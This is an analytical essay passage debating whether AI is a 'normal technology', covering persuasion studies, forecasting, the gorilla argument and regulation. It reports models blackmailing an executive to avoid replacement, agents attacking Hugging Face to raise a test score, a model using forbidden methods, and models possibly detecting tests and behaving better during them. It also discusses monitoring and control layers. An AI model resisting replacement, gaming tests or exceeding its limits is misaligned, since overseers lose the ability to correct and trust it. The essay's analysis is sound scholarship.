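In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built an influential argument on the difference between capability and power. They explained it further in a newsletter of the same name.

1. Intelligence is hard to define across species, and it is not the property that matters for judging the effects of AI. What matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.
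2. People owe their power mostly to their tools, and much less to their biology.
3. AI is another such tool. The relevant comparison is therefore between an AI system and people who have AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI system is the more intelligent of the two.
4. AI does good or harm when people put it to use, which is slow and passes through firms, regulators and courts. Each of them can shape the result or stop it.

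Omdurman supports the second step about as well as a single battle can. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and expect profound effects, so by "normal" they don't mean harmless. They claim that people can stay in control without solving *alignment*, the problem of giving an AI system goals that fit what people want. They would rely on audits before and during use, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, and giving each program access only to what it needs.

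They take the same approach to misuse. A model may do exactly the same thing when it writes a fraudulent email as when it writes an honest one, so they expect little from attempts to make models refuse. The better defences come later, in the filters that catch the email and the browsers that block fake websites.

One reply is that an AI agent can use tools too. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, argues that the comparison in step 3 is true only by definition, because it counts any improvement in AI as an improvement in the people who have it. The essay compares this with the history of chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he said he would stake his life on Garry Kasparov beating Deep Blue by six games to nil. Kasparov lost the rematch the following year, then argued for two decades that a person with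 a computer would beat the best computer alone. According to the essay, the human partner became useless around 2013.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered a similar objection from the writer Scott Alexander in *AI as Normal Technology*. They wrote that advances in AI often improve what people can do, so they can raise human performance as well as AI performance. They accept that a chess player can hardly do better than defer to the program, but they think this is because chess rewards fast calculation, and few real tasks do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* responds with the example of predicting protein shapes, where people had reached an accuracy of about 40% and AlphaFold reached about 90%. It denies that speed made the difference.

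Their answer works only where the person still adds something. In the invented chess figures given earlier, a partner who makes a weak program better makes a strong one worse. But the claim about control does not depend on the claim about skill, because people can control a machine without being better at its task. Kitchener could not fire 600 rounds a minute himself, but he controlled guns that could. People do have to notice when the machine is going wrong and still be able to stop it. This is easy with a gun, because it stops when the gunner lets go of the trigger.

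Whether AI stays easy to control depends partly on how the system responds to being controlled. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, to which Alexander contributed, agrees that audits and monitoring will work while AI systems are not much more capable than people. It uses computer security to illustrate what changes after that. A good password will probably protect someone from ordinary criminals, but someone facing a national intelligence service has to worry about whether his own staff work for the enemy, and a password doesn't help with that. The comparison assumes that the AI system is an adversary, which is the point in dispute. It does show that the success of ordinary precautions against ordinary threats is little evidence that they would work against a much more capable adversary.

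The two sides also disagree about how cautious people are with AI now. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as typing up dictated notes. In 2024, about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The surveys evidently asked different people different questions. Even the higher figure would not show that doctors depend on AI, because a doctor who asks for a second opinion already has their own.

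### How far AI can outdo people at persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They reasoned that chance limits how well anyone can do at many real-world tasks, and that people are already close to that limit.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages about it with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. In the experiments on opinions, conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the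 average change compared with that group, in percentage points.

| Persuader | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They picked the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders had an individual estimate above the AI average.

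In a further experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Their conversations raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and conversations with AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These results don't quite contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy usually isn't against one's interests, and for most people neither is giving a few pence to help children. A clearer test would be whether AI is much better than a professional fraudster at talking people out of their savings, but nobody could ethically run that experiment. Still, the reasoning behind the prediction looks wrong, at least for typed conversation.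 If trained people were already close to the limit of persuasion, AI could not have moved opinions about one and a half times as far as some of the best debaters in the world.

AI's lead over the debaters depended on the length and speed of its messages. A debater's average message had 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI systems sent 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

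Persuasion in writing depends partly on speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected machines to beat people where speed matters. The machines' lead may be smaller in speech, because people talk several times faster than the roughly 34 words a minute the debaters typed, and a talking machine can go no faster than its listener can follow.

Being more persuasive is also not the same as having power over people. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to almost nothing. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A persuader also has to reach people, and few voters will volunteer for a 15-minute typed argument about policy.

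Any power could go to the campaigns that can afford the best systems, as it went to the army with machine guns at Omdurman, or to the companies that supply those systems. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for. Hiram Maxim had no such control over the guns he sold, because whoever held one could fire it.

### Forecasting and the limit set by chance

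The forecasting half of the prediction is harder to test, because a small advantage is hard to distinguish from luck. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, which for a single event is

(p − x)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a party has a true 70% chance of winning an election. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. One who says 60% scores 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. Most of either score comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. It would take about 340 independent events like this one to clearly distinguish the difference of 0.01 from luck.

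Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that chance can leave the best forecasters little room to improve, but they have less reason to think that people have already reached that point. AI Futures Project points out that someone looking for the human limit in 1980 would have named professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began to measure forecasts properly in the 1980s, and this work identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did much better. Teams and better ways of combining forecasts then raised the standard again. AI as Normal Technology replies that the limit was never fixed and moves as data and training improve, sometimes with help from AI.

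This makes the prediction hard to refute. If the human team may use any AI system, it can copy that system's forecast and at worst tie. The original wording allowed "simple automated tools", so a fair test would have to list those tools beforehand. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the predictions about persuasion and forecasting "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". That is nearly right for persuasion, but a forecasting win over individual amateurs, or on a few dozen questions, would not be enough to refute the prediction.

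### Novices in a laboratory

Comparing AI with people who have AI assumes that those people can use it well. A Maxim gun multiplied a small crew's firepower many times over, but AI does not always help its user that much.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial prompted by the concern that language models, which do well on written biology tests, might help amateurs do dangerous work. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and worked independently on five tasks that stand in for the workflow scientists use to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. Of the participants who had language models to help, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those who did not.

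This is good evidence that a capable tool doesn't necessarily make its user capable. The models could presumably explain each task, but the novices still had to do it by hand. The Maxim gun automated reloading, which had limited its users, whereas written advice leaves the hardest part of laboratory work to the person.

Too few people succeeded for the trial to show whether the models helped, hurt or made no difference. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to roughly four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from nine percentage points worse to six points better, and six points would nearly double the success rate. The models also date from the middle of 2025, and newer ones may help more, although the growth in time horizons since then has mostly been in software, where the agent can do the work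 itself. The trial didn't test trained biologists, who already have the manual skill and might lack only the advice.

### The gorilla comparison

The arguments so far are about people who use a tool. Nick Bostrom's gorilla comparison is about what happens if the machine itself has the advantage. In the 2015 radio interview mentioned earlier, he said that intelligence explains people's power over other animals, and that machines more intelligent than people "could be very powerful relative to us". The argument has the following steps.

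- G1. What happens to gorillas depends more on people than on gorillas.
- G2. People have this power because they are more intelligent.
- G3. Machines may become more intelligent than people.
- G4. That advantage would give the machines power over people, as it gave people power over gorillas.
- Conclusion: what happens to people could come to depend on machines.

G1 is true, and it shows that malice isn't necessary. People who clear a forest for farmland usually have nothing against gorillas.

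G2 needs more care. A person alone in the forest without tools has no power over a gorilla, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human power comes from tools. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the tools themselves came from intelligence. Both points seem right. The human advantage is the intelligence of many people over many generations, stored in tools, books and institutions, which a single clever animal would not have. But an AI agent starts with some of that advantage, because its model has trained on much of what people have written and it can use their software.

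G3 depends on which abilities one counts, as the definitions of intelligence showed. An advantage in persuasion or computer security would matter here, unlike one in arithmetic.

Most of the dispute is about G4. A September 2026 essay in Notes from the Circus objects that the gorilla comparison offers an image of helplessness instead of an argument. Someone who uses it should say what the machine could do, and how it would turn this into power over people who may resist. People currently build AI agents, choose what they learn, supply their electricity and can switch them off, whereas gorillas never had this control over people. But gorillas also never gave people the means to gain power over them. Firms give AI agents passwords, money and access to their computers because it is profitable, so the agents do not have to seize them.

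The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a related objection, that the most powerful people in the world are not the cleverest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that powerful people hire clever ones, so intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient. This defence is weaker than it appears, because hiring intelligence has usually given power to the employer. The physicists who built the atom bomb were cleverer than most of the people who employed them, but they had little say in where it was dropped. The pattern could break if the employer became dependent on an employee it could no longer check, replace or do without.

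### Why a powerful machine would act against people

Even if G4 is true, the conclusion is only that machines would be able to decide what happens to people. The usual reason for expecting them to decide badly is Bostrom's argument about *instrumental convergence*. Many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. A system might therefore resist being shut down even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't finish its task if it is off.

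Notes from the Circus considers this the strongest argument for the risk, but notes that it assumes a system that already pursues a goal. The argument does not show that any particular model has a stable goal, or that a model with one could defeat every attempt to restrain it. The essay is similarly cautious about an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025. In a fictional company, models sometimes tried to prevent their own replacement by blackmailing an executive over an affair, although nobody had told them to. The researchers had deliberately limited the models' options to failing or causing harm, so the experiment shows that models can do this, but not how often they would if they had other options.

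In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looks for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous. As she states it, the argument is that such systems are likely to pursue goals, that those goals are likely to be very bad for people, and that the systems would be able to take control.

Her main objection to the claim about goals is that "goal-directed" covers very different things. One extreme is a system that does whatever would best serve its goal. If told to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, it might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire. The other extreme is a thermostat. She imagines systems in between that work well towards a result in familiar conditions without looking for strange new ways to reach it. For example, a machine with a huge number of fixed reactions could tidy a house every day without ever trying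 to lock out the people who make it untidy. If the first kind of system is dangerous, buyers have a reason to prefer a less extreme one, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules.

She also doubts that an AI system's goals must be far from human ones. People's values differ without causing a disaster, so the question is how close the system's goals need to be. A well-known argument holds that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single one, such as the dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. Grace answers that faces could be called fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks dreadful. But leaving out the nose is a mistake people make when they draw from memory, and programs that learn from photographs almost never do it.

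Her essay is useful partly because it describes what the world would look like if her objections were right. In one version, most demand would be for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Stein's finding that functions that take actions now account for most downloads counts against that version. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't resemble her tidy house machine, because they found a strange new way to reach a result. They don't resemble the builder of the mining empire either, because as far as anyone can tell, they were after the score on a test. Her point about faces is harder to judge. The same models can usually describe what people want very accurately, but they don't always act on it, as when GPT-5.6 Sol used methods that its tasks had forbidden.

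### Rules for machines with a driver, and without one

People have made cars tolerable with licences, crash tests and liability. If AI is a normal technology, similar rules should do much to make it tolerable too. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for *resilience*, the ability to absorb harm and adapt quickly, and warn that drastic restrictions could make things worse. They also think there is time to adapt. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, uses law firms to illustrate their distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when firms widely adopt the tool. Lawmakers can watch diffusion happen and respond to it.

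Licences, crash tests and liability all rely on a driver, though, and an AI agent may not have one.

A driving test examines the person who will make the decisions on the road. The user of an AI agent may only type in a task and leave the agent to carry it out, so licensing users would largely test the wrong party. A regulator could test the model instead, but a company may replace its model within months, while a person who passes a driving test remains roughly the same driver for years. Results can also depend heavily on the harness, as Astra's did in the puzzle games, so the regulator would have to decide which combination of model and harness to test.

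A crash test works because a wall in a laboratory is much like a wall beside a road, and the car behaves the same way in both crashes. Emissions tests of Volkswagen cars in the 2010s were misleading because the company's engineers had written software that detected a test and reduced pollution until it was over. An AI model may detect a test and behave better during it without anyone writing software for that purpose, a possibility that worries METR. A crash test also assumes that the car does not seek out collisions. It measures how well people survive a failure and cannot show what a system will do when somebody obstructs it.

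Liability gives people a reason to be careful if they could have prevented the harm and can pay for it. Krook's proposals for users and developers at least partly address the first condition. The second fails when the damage exceeds what a firm owns. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs an agent with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the firm can lose only $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million, and it has a tenth of the incentive it should have to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could estimate the probability of the damage.

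People who accept the gorilla comparison argue that regulation should start earlier. If a system might become too capable to restrain, rules that apply only after it causes harm in use come too late, so governments should control what companies build. AI Futures Project wants alignment as well as control for the same reason. Notes from the Circus accepts that uncertainty can justify precaution, but would first ask when a system that can read confidential data will break its operators' rules about using that data. This question is narrower, and a regulator could use the answer.

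Some useful rules don't depend on settling this dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend several layers of protection, including limits on autonomy and access, more than one authorisation for important actions, monitoring, and preparations for recovery. These rules govern what an agent can reach, how long it can work between checks, and who finds out when it meets a restriction. They would make sense for an agent that is merely unreliable, and they would also hinder one that was trying to get round them.

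A 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines that go off when a victim steps on them and permits similar charges that a soldier has to set off. These may be just as deadly, but a person has to decide to use them. China, Russia and the United States never joined the treaty. A similar rule for AI agents might require a human decision before any payment above a certain sum, or before any action against somebody else's computer. How well the rule worked would depend on how much attention that person paid, and paying attention is harder for a clerk with 500 requests to approve in a morning than for a soldier with one charge to watch.
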